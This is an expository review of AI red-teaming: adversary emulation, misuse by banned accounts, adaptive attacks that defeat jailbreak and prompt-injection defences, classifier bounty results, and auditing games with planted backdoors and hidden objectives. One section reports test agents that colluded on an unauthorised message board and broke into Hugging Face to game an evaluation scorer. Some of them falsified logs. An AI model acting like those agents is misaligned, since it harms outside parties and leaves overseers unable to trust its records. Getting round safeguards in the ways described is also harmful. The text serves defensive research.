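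Emulation plans for AI systems are at a much earlier stage than the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter describe MITRE's initial scenarios, which include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code lets testers choose which model to attack, and MITRE plans to connect it to Caldera, its software for automating emulation. This will make it easier to repeat a test on several models, but a scenario built around one kind of attack is not yet a profile of a particular attacker.

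### Choosing the profile, the people and the tools

Red-teaming is expensive, so a company can emulate only a few of the adversaries it might face. Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing the size of each risk against how likely somebody is to exploit it. The most capable adversary isn't always the best one to emulate. A state with its own weapons chemists would gain little from the chatbot in the previous section, while a lone amateur might gain a lot, so the amateur is the better profile for testing the weapons probe. The state is the better profile for testing whether the model's weights can be stolen.

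Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, grade attackers by capability. OC3 stands for persistent attackers who don't work for a state, OC4 for some leading institutions with strong hacking skills, and OC5 for the best-resourced states. Companies can generally hire red teams to simulate the first two, but no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Gekker and colleagues propose making up for the missing skill by giving testers an employee's credentials, entry to the building or full knowledge of the system at the start, as if they had already done what only a state could do. This seems a sensible substitute, although it tests only the defences that remain after that point. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market.

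The right people to involve depend on the harm being tested. Sinha and colleagues advise consulting chemists or virologists about weapons and psychologists about damage to users' mental health. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who red-team AI have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is in English. This can hide weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a Chinese-language benchmark that exposed safety failures English benchmarks had missed.

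Experts can also be the wrong people to play the attacker. A virologist playing an amateur knows which questions to ask and notices when an answer is wrong, and so may get useful help where a real amateur would not. An expert may also underestimate the help, dismissing as elementary an answer that would have saved an amateur weeks. It would be better for people with the amateur's level of training to hold the conversations and for experts to grade the results.

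Automation makes testing faster, cheaper and broader. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless favour combining machines and people, citing a review of red-teaming on 100 generative AI products which found that human oversight remained indispensable. They also warn that the success rate from one automated session may not be reproducible, so testers should run the session several times.

The amount of automation should fit the adversary's profile as well. A program that sends 10,000 requests in an hour is a good imitation of an attacker who has automated their own work, but a poor one of someone who types in a chat window and loses their account at the third flag. For any profile, automation is useful for repeating old attacks each time the developer changes the defence.

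### Rules of engagement

The red team and its *host*, the organisation under test, agree on the rules of engagement. These include *red lines*, which are things the testers must not do even if a real attacker would. For the weapons probe, the rules might forbid testers from trying out any instructions they obtain and require them to store those instructions where nobody else can read them.

Sinha and colleagues, writing in September 2025, divide the duties as follows.

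| Matter | The host's duties | The red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Aims and scope | Define the scope, the desired outcomes, the adversaries in order of priority and the evidence it wants, such as reports or demonstrations | Advise on the rules from experience, then follow them and put the host's goals first |
| Legal position | Protect good-faith testers through bug bounties and research exemptions, within reason | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed limits |
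| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report vulnerabilities in line with that policy |
| Informing other affected parties | Settle who is responsible, follow the established procedure if it is the host, and keep the testers up to date | Follow the procedure if responsible, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

The legal row matters most to researchers whom the developer hasn't hired. Sinha and colleagues report that leading AI companies' usage policies often did not protect good-faith security research. A researcher who emulates a criminal convincingly will look like one to the company's monitoring, and may lose their account or face legal action. A company that wants outsiders to find its weaknesses has to promise in advance not to punish them.

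The last row refers to *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. With AI, one company's fix may not be enough. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Many flaws in AI systems also have no known fix, so Sinha and colleagues suggest disclosure may need longer timelines and more parties.

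Gekker and colleagues would add deadlines for the host, such as two weeks to fix an urgent problem and four weeks for a high-priority one, followed by a retest. They also want the rules to specify when a red team may work without the security staff's knowledge, because a test the staff know about can't show whether they would have noticed a real attack.

### Intelligence on people who misuse models

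AI companies can watch attackers at work in a way that most security firms cannot, because attackers type their requests into the companies' own products. In the most detailed public analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 actions from summaries of each account's activity and matched them to techniques in ATT&CK.

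Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69 per cent used it to help develop attack tools, nearly always malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered, and those 54 had higher risk scores than average. About 80 per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, so a red team that tests only the chat window emulates a minority of known attackers.

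The risk scores need some explanation. Security analysts traditionally multiply three factors,

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{impact},$$

so that the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add up scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. Someone who builds working malicious software but has no known victim would score zero under multiplication, and they want to catch that person early. The price, as they acknowledge, is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A red team can use it to decide which profiles deserve attention, but not to estimate expected losses.

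The usual signs of a dangerous attacker were weak guides to risk. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, so it accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation ($0.27^2 \approx 0.07$). The clearest example is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Emulators who worked through the 30 techniques by hand would therefore miss this automation, the group's main distinguishing feature.

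Guru and colleagues found no ATT&CK numbers for this kind of autonomous activity. MITRE has begun to cover it. A Center for Threat-Informed Defense page shows an ATT&CK entry based on Anthropic's November 2025 report of the GTG-1002 campaign, which targeted about 30 organisations. VentureBeat reports that an AI model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds another AI-assisted campaign, against Mexican government systems, and new techniques that involve AI.

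The 832 accounts are probably not typical, because Anthropic had caught all of them and Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to analyse. People who were never caught, or who ran an open model on their own computers, are missing. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but better detection may explain part of the increase. The accounts also involve only hacking, so for the weapons probe the company would have to build its own profile, perhaps from accounts that its filters had already flagged.

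### Models acting on their own

Testers had much less evidence to work from when the adversary was the model itself. As late as September 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk or had shown misalignment only in artificial scenarios. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents on harmless tasks began hacking when they met an obstacle, without any malicious instruction, but this was also an experiment. Testers emulating a misaligned model therefore had to invent its goals and guess how it would pursue them.

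A real case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's 2026 reprint of their report. One of them summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

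The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

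Accounts of the agents' goal changed as evidence came in. The Decoder initially reported that they had broken in to steal the evaluation's solutions. The investigators concluded that their main aim was to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The difference matters for an emulator because an agent seeking the answers should stop once it has them, while one trying to get a cheat past the scorer has a reason to attack whatever records or checks its work.

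These agents did try to tamper with logs. The noze summary reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so a profile based only on transcripts would include some behaviour the agents had invented. The victim's records can help check the transcripts. According to the Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of roughly 17,600 events.

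### A profile based on the Hugging Face incident

The record is good enough to replace several guesses about the adversary. Testers can now give an emulated model a goal that real agents pursued, a better score, instead of escape or revenge. They can let many copies share what they learn, keep them working for days, and expect some to falsify the evidence. They can also include agents that refuse to join in, and check whether a defence uses them. OpenAI's report suggests that human attackers may adopt similar groups of agents, so the profile could also help testers emulate those attackers. In October 2026 OpenAI described work on testing monitors against recorded and simulated incidents.

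The number of agents makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It would be tempting to write into the profile that 58 per cent of agents will join an attack, since 700 out of 1,200 did. But the agents read the same message board, and copies of one model tend to behave alike. Statisticians adjust for this kind of dependence with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ measures how similar their behaviour is, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for identical behaviour. Even at a modest $\rho = 0.1$, an invented figure, the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. If the whole group followed a few early messages, the incident is closer to a single observation.

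The agents also came from one developer and were taking one kind of test. The ExploitGym tasks involved hacking, so the agents only had to choose the wrong target. The incident gives little idea of how the same models would behave while doing a company's accounts. It also can't represent a model with a lasting hidden aim that behaves well under observation and waits for a better opportunity. Testers still have to invent that adversary, and they should say that it is invented.

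Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* questions how much the incident reveals about the models. If that view is right, it is more useful to copy the environment, including whatever allowed supposedly isolated agents to communicate and reach another company's systems. An emulation should probably copy both the agents and the environment, because a profile of the agents alone can't show which of the developer's mistakes they relied on. It also needs to keep outside systems strictly off limits. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a developer and its testers could not have consented on its behalf in any rules of engagement between themselves.

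More cases would show which parts of the profile apply to other models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents, in which agents left their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motivated the most serious ones and how training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers in charge. Testers could then compare agents from several developers on several kinds of task and remove from the profile anything specific to ExploitGym.

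## Testing safeguards with attackers who adapt

An emulation plan copies what past attackers did. Someone attacking a safeguard can see whether an attempt worked and then try something else, so a test that only replays old attacks can make a weak safeguard look strong.

Suppose the company with the weapons probe collects 1,000 jailbreaks that people posted online last year. It trains the probe on 800 of them and finds that the probe flags 198 of the other 200. This is useful evidence of how well the probe catches people who copy old jailbreaks. But the people who wrote those 200 weren't trying to get past the probe. A new attacker who gets a refusal will change the request and try again, and one who knows about the probe can look for requests that it scores as harmless.

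Training the probe on old jailbreaks can raise its score on a list of them without making new ones harder to find. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks, in which they use their knowledge of the safeguard to search for inputs that get past it.

### Nine defences for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem first. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The re-tests kept to the threat model in each original paper, including its limit on how far the attacker could alter a picture. Breaking that limit would have made the attacks easy without testing the original claims.

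Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*. The standard attack uses the gradient to find small changes to a picture that will fool the classifier. A defence can make the gradient useless for this search even though the same changes would still fool the classifier. This can happen when the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, adds randomness, or passes the picture through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. Some designers did this on purpose and others by accident.

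With attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers broke six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy on the altered pictures to between 0 and 9 per cent, and one partly, cutting it to 55 per cent. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used *adversarial training*, in which developers train the classifier on attacked pictures. They kept 47 and 15 per cent accuracy. These are poor figures for a working product, but the re-test didn't contradict what the designers of the 47 per cent defence had claimed.

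The paper lists five signs that a defence is only hindering the test.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many | The longer attack is strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| An attacker without access to the model beats one with full access | Full access includes everything the outsider has |
| An attack sometimes fails even with no limit on changes to the picture | Without a limit the attacker could replace the whole picture |
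| Random guessing finds damaging changes that the gradient attack missed | A working gradient should lead to them |
| A much looser limit on changes doesn't raise the success rate | Every change that the old limit allowed is still available |

In each case an attacker with more options or better information does no better than a weaker one, or does worse. The defence can't cause this, so the stronger attack must be badly made. The designers of the adversarial training method that kept 47 per cent accuracy had run all five checks themselves. The checks don't catch every faulty test, and passing them shows only that the attack was competent.

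Similar checks work for a chatbot. If testers who know the filter's full design do worse than outsiders who have only the chat window, something is wrong with the testers' method. The same is true if their attack fails even when the filter is switched off.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers on language models have mostly not learned from this history. According to the paper, they now test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or run a general attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The paper describes this as worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier.

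The group, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Number | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95 per cent for all three |
| Further training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96 to 100 per cent |
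| Separate filters on inputs or outputs | 4 | Above 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95 per cent for one; for the other, the model did the attacker's task about as well as with no defence |

The original papers for most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, had a reported rate of 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. When the group ran the fixed attacks against two of the prompt-based defences, as few as 1 per cent got through, so the original results seem to have been reported honestly. However, those tests didn't measure how well the defences resist attackers who adapt.

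One result gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, fell to 76 per cent of attacks when testers didn't know how the check worked and 95 per cent when they did. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but most succeeded even when the check was secret.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure and these procedures differed. The automated attacks on the filters also had access to the filter's confidence score, which users wouldn't normally see. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they're easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

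People did even better than the programs. More than 500 took part in an online competition, many with only limited information about the system they were attacking, and they beat every defence they faced. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human testers 100 per cent. The human figure counts a test as beaten if any participant beat it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. It is still the relevant figure for a developer, because a public chatbot also faces many attackers.

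### A procedure for the test

Testers should start with a full description of the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for human testers at AI companies, for the same reason Kerckhoffs thought a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. It also saves money, since testers don't spend time working out what an employee could quickly tell them.

They then need to run the same requests on the model with its safeguards removed. Without this baseline, a useless answer could mean that the safeguard worked or that the model never had the knowledge. The baseline also gives a standard for judging partial answers. If graders mark each answer against a list of the information it should contain, the useful quantity is

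$$r = \frac{\text{score of the answer obtained by the attack}}{\text{average score of the undefended model's answers}}.$$

An $r$ of 1 means that the safeguard made no difference to what the attacker learned.

Attacks that get past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but its scores fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of a kind that had beaten an earlier filter. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so under the first attack the model did little better than chance. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

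Evaluators should raise the attack budget in steps, for example from 100 attempts to 1,000 and then 10,000, and record the success rate at each step. If the rate is still rising at the last step, the final figure depends more on where testing stopped than on the safeguard. A flat curve is better evidence, although a single program may keep repeating the same ineffective attack. The later steps should therefore also bring in new people and methods.

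Some of those people should be experts at breaking models. Nasr and colleagues also advise academic researchers to attack their own defence by hand before publishing it, because its designer is often in the best position to see where it is weak. People also need to check the grading, because automated graders are models themselves and an attack can fool them much as it fools a filter. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every attack by hand.

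Finally, the testers measure how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses, because a filter that refuses everything would pass every attack test. They use exactly the same settings as in the attacks. If developers report a strict setting's resistance to attacks alongside a lenient setting's refusal rate, the combined results don't describe any one version of the product.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to product

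Anthropic followed much of this procedure over several rounds when it tested its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and developers train the classifiers on them. When a new danger turns up, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

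The threat model covers someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That person would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so the developers focused on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on nearly all questions in a field. An attacker who gets one answer by luck is a smaller concern.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including academics, professional testers and motivated newcomers. Roughly 183 were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and gave them ten questions to get it to answer. Anthropic paid up to \$15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and \$95,000 in total. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much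 as an undefended model's answer ($r \ge 0.5$). For most of the programme, participants could see which answers had passed and try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and surveys that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that standard, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an undefended model's, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question, and over 30 answered the easiest. The same classifiers would therefore have looked much worse if all ten questions had been easy.

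Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to estimate what the classifiers would do to a real weapons project. Suppose that the project has $N$ steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of a detailed answer at every step is

$$0.6^N,$$

or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. Their own version also allows for partial answers, and they present it as an illustration. It probably flatters the classifiers, since it treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere or keep trying.

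The participants' highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that collected marks through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after the output classifier had raised an alarm. Testing the classifier by itself would have missed the error.

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7 per cent more computation. It also blocked more than 95 per cent of a large set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model's refusal training alone. But people had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype,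 and nobody had set out to beat the new version. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system could both withstand determined attackers and rarely refuse ordinary requests.

The 2026 paper largely fixes this. Cunningham and colleagues first tested the older design further, and participants found universal jailbreaks after all. One reason was that its output classifier had no access to the user's request, so some harmful answers looked innocent. The developers replaced the pair of classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was harder to jailbreak but used 50 per cent more compute. They then used two classifiers in sequence, with a first that needs little compute and a larger second that only processes suspicious exchanges. In the final system the first classifier is a probe. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second,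 and the system combines both scores to make its decision.

The test used eight questions this time. A "high-risk" jailbreak got the model to answer more than five of them in half the detail the undefended model gave, and a universal one got it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
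| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk jailbreak they found took 30 hours. The large saving in computation is easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the older design's discovery rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and bounty terms changed during the testing.

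The third row shows why testers have to raise the budget in steps. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The "none" in the last row therefore applies only to the people who tried and the time they had.

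The refusal figures are averages over all traffic, and most people never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry student may be refused much more often than the average suggests, so developers should report refusals separately for the people most likely to be wrongly refused.

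### Expert time as a measure of strength

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass or fail result can't distinguish stronger safeguards from weaker ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, using an attack that was already public. For another system, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

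The time it takes to break a model's safeguards depends heavily on what the attacker wants and which company made the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gave the example of a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies attributes the improvement in robustness mainly to the money and effort that companies put into particular safeguards. This would also explain why a model can seem almost unbreakable in a company's report even though people on social media break it the same afternoon.

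The figures from 2026 mostly concern hacking. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a time of about six hours. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

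For the next release, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years of work for a single AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and also used human experts and outside testers. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's report on the model, the UK institute still found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

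The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six hours in 2026 does not mean that safeguards got weaker, because one figure is for biology and the other is for hacking. The testers have also improved, so a defence could get twice as good and still be broken in the same time. Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress.

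Luck adds more uncertainty. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work, so that the time $T$ to a jailbreak follows

$$\Pr[T \le t] = 1 - e^{-t/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average time over many attempts. A single success after seven hours is then compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours (a 95 per cent interval). Real experts learn as they go, so the formula is too simple, but it shows how little one attempt can establish. Several teams should attack the same system separately, and the report should give all their times, including those of teams that gave up.

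An estimate in dollars is easier to compare with an attacker's likely budget. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the July 2026 tests broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under \$300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried. They may not withstand others, given the UK institute's results against GPT-5.6 before its launch. OpenAI's later fixes and the testers' different methods may partly explain why the two sets of GPT-5.6 results differ.

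### Whether such attackers exist

People who prefer realistic threat models can object that these tests assume an unrealistic attacker, since few criminals have a safeguard's design documents, a cluster of chips and a month to work on an attack. Nasr and colleagues don't claim that such attackers are common. They assume a large computing budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they leave how hard it is to break for later research. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also needs to know how hard its defences are to break, and it can't learn that from a 95 per cent success rate by an attacker with almost no limits.

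The objection is weaker than it looks because many of the successful attackers were fairly ordinary. The competition entrants who beat every defence they faced often had little information, and the institute's ten-minute jailbreak came from the public internet. Many individuals could afford a \$300 attack. The people who broke the older Constitutional Classifiers spent an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak, which is substantial work but doesn't require the resources of a state.

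Finding a jailbreak and using it also take different levels of skill. Once an expert posts one online, a novice only has to copy it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a draft rating scheme that makes this distinction. The scheme comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would score each hacking jailbreak from zero to three on four points: how much capability it gives the attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The forum warns against relying on the scheme while it is still collecting comments.

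Capability counts most in the scheme. A jailbreak, however clever, scores zero on capability if the attacker could do the same thing with tools already available. This stops testers from treating every policy violation as a disaster, which answers the fair part of the objection. It also means a score can go out of date in either direction. A jailbreak that gives real help today may be worthless to an attacker in two years, when weaker and cheaper models can do the same work without one.

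The UK institute makes a similar argument for safeguards that only delay attackers. Strong protection on the most capable models gives defenders an "adaptation buffer", a period in which they know that a dangerous capability exists but most attackers can't yet use it. In that time, hospitals can patch their software and governments can prepare. The length of the buffer depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find and how quickly the developer notices and closes it. A safeguard that takes experts thirty hours to break adds little time if the developer then takes six months to respond.

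## Testing interpretability tools on models with planted flaws

Interpretability tools, which explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can mislead users without any sign of error, so researchers test them on models whose flaws they already know. They train a flaw into a model, give the model to people who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether the tool helps them find it.

The weapons probe would need this kind of test against the fourth adversary in its threat model, the model itself. Researchers often call a model with a planted flaw a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

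### How an auditing game works

In an *auditing game*, a red team plants the flaw and a blue team looks for it. The usual steps are:

1. The red team chooses a flaw, such as a habit of flattering users, and trains it into a copy of an ordinary model.
2. It measures how often the model shows the flaw, to make sure the training worked. It then usually trains the model not to admit to the flaw, because otherwise the blue team could simply ask.
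3. The blue team receives the model, a fixed amount of time and an agreed level of access, but no information about the flaw.
4. The blue team commits itself to an answer, with its evidence, before anyone reveals the truth.
5. A referee compares the answer with what the red team planted.

To score a tool, researchers run the game with it and without it. The tool's *uplift* is the difference between the two success rates,

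$$\text{uplift} = \frac{k_{\text{tool}}}{n_{\text{tool}}} - \frac{k_{\text{none}}}{n_{\text{none}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of models the auditor examined in each condition and $k$ the number of flaws found.

Suppose an auditor without the tool finds the flaw in 12 of 40 models, and with the tool finds it in 20 of a separate 40. The success rates are 30 and 50 per cent, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval is

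$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.21,$$

or about -1 to 41 points. After 80 audits, the tool might do nothing, or it might more than double the auditor's success. With 160 models in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 9.5 and 30.5 points, but few research groups can afford to build 320 flawed models.

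Researchers need fewer models if they use the same 40 in both conditions. If the auditor with the tool finds the original 12 flaws and eight more, the conditions differ on eight flaws, all in the tool's favour. By luck alone, all eight would favour the same condition less than 1 per cent of the time ($2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 0.008$). But people who have already found a flaw can't search for it again with an open mind, so researchers need either a second set of people, whose skill may differ, or an AI auditor that starts each search with no memory of the last.

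### Trojans in an image classifier

In an early test of this kind, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 *trojans*, or backdoors, in a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). One trojan made the network label almost any picture as a bullfrog if a certain smiley emoji was pasted on it. Another made it label pictures as cicadas if they happened to contain a fork.

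Casper and colleagues first tested 16 *saliency* methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's decision. They gave each method pictures that already contained a pasted-on trigger and measured how well the highlighted area matched the trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple program that marks the edges of objects without using the network. Without that baseline, the highlighted pictures might have looked fairly convincing.

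The test was also easier than a real search, because someone searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have a picture of it. Casper and colleagues therefore tested seven methods that generate pictures from scratch to provoke a chosen wrong answer, and judged them by how much the pictures helped people recognise the trigger. These methods achieved more with less information, though they left much room for improvement. The method that did best on average adjusts the inner settings of an image generator until its pictures mislead the network, and the group went on to build two new variants of it.

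The trojans varied in strength. Those triggered by a pasted patch worked on 92 to 98 per cent of test pictures, and those triggered by a change in the style of the whole picture worked on 82 to 100 per cent. Those triggered by ordinary objects, such as the fork, worked on only 31 to 43 per cent, and Casper and colleagues think these may be the most realistic. They also note that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so a tool that finds a trojan may still miss a weaker flaw that the network learned by accident.

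### One hidden motive, with and without the training data

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can be questioned and may have something to conceal. Much of the later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their red team gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted would earn a high score from a *reward model*, the program that rates a language model's answers during training.

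*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the red team built the model. Its training text included invented documents about a non-existent Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate, but it was hard to find the single motive behind dozens of seemingly unrelated behaviours.

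According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human blue teams found the planted flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this success depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented study. In a follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents and found the same problem with one tool. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly as an indirect way to search for incriminating text.

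A real auditor may not be able to rely on such text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data responsible for a flaw might be extremely rare, or that the flaw might not come from any particular data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The team trained the tool only on general text, without the invented documents.

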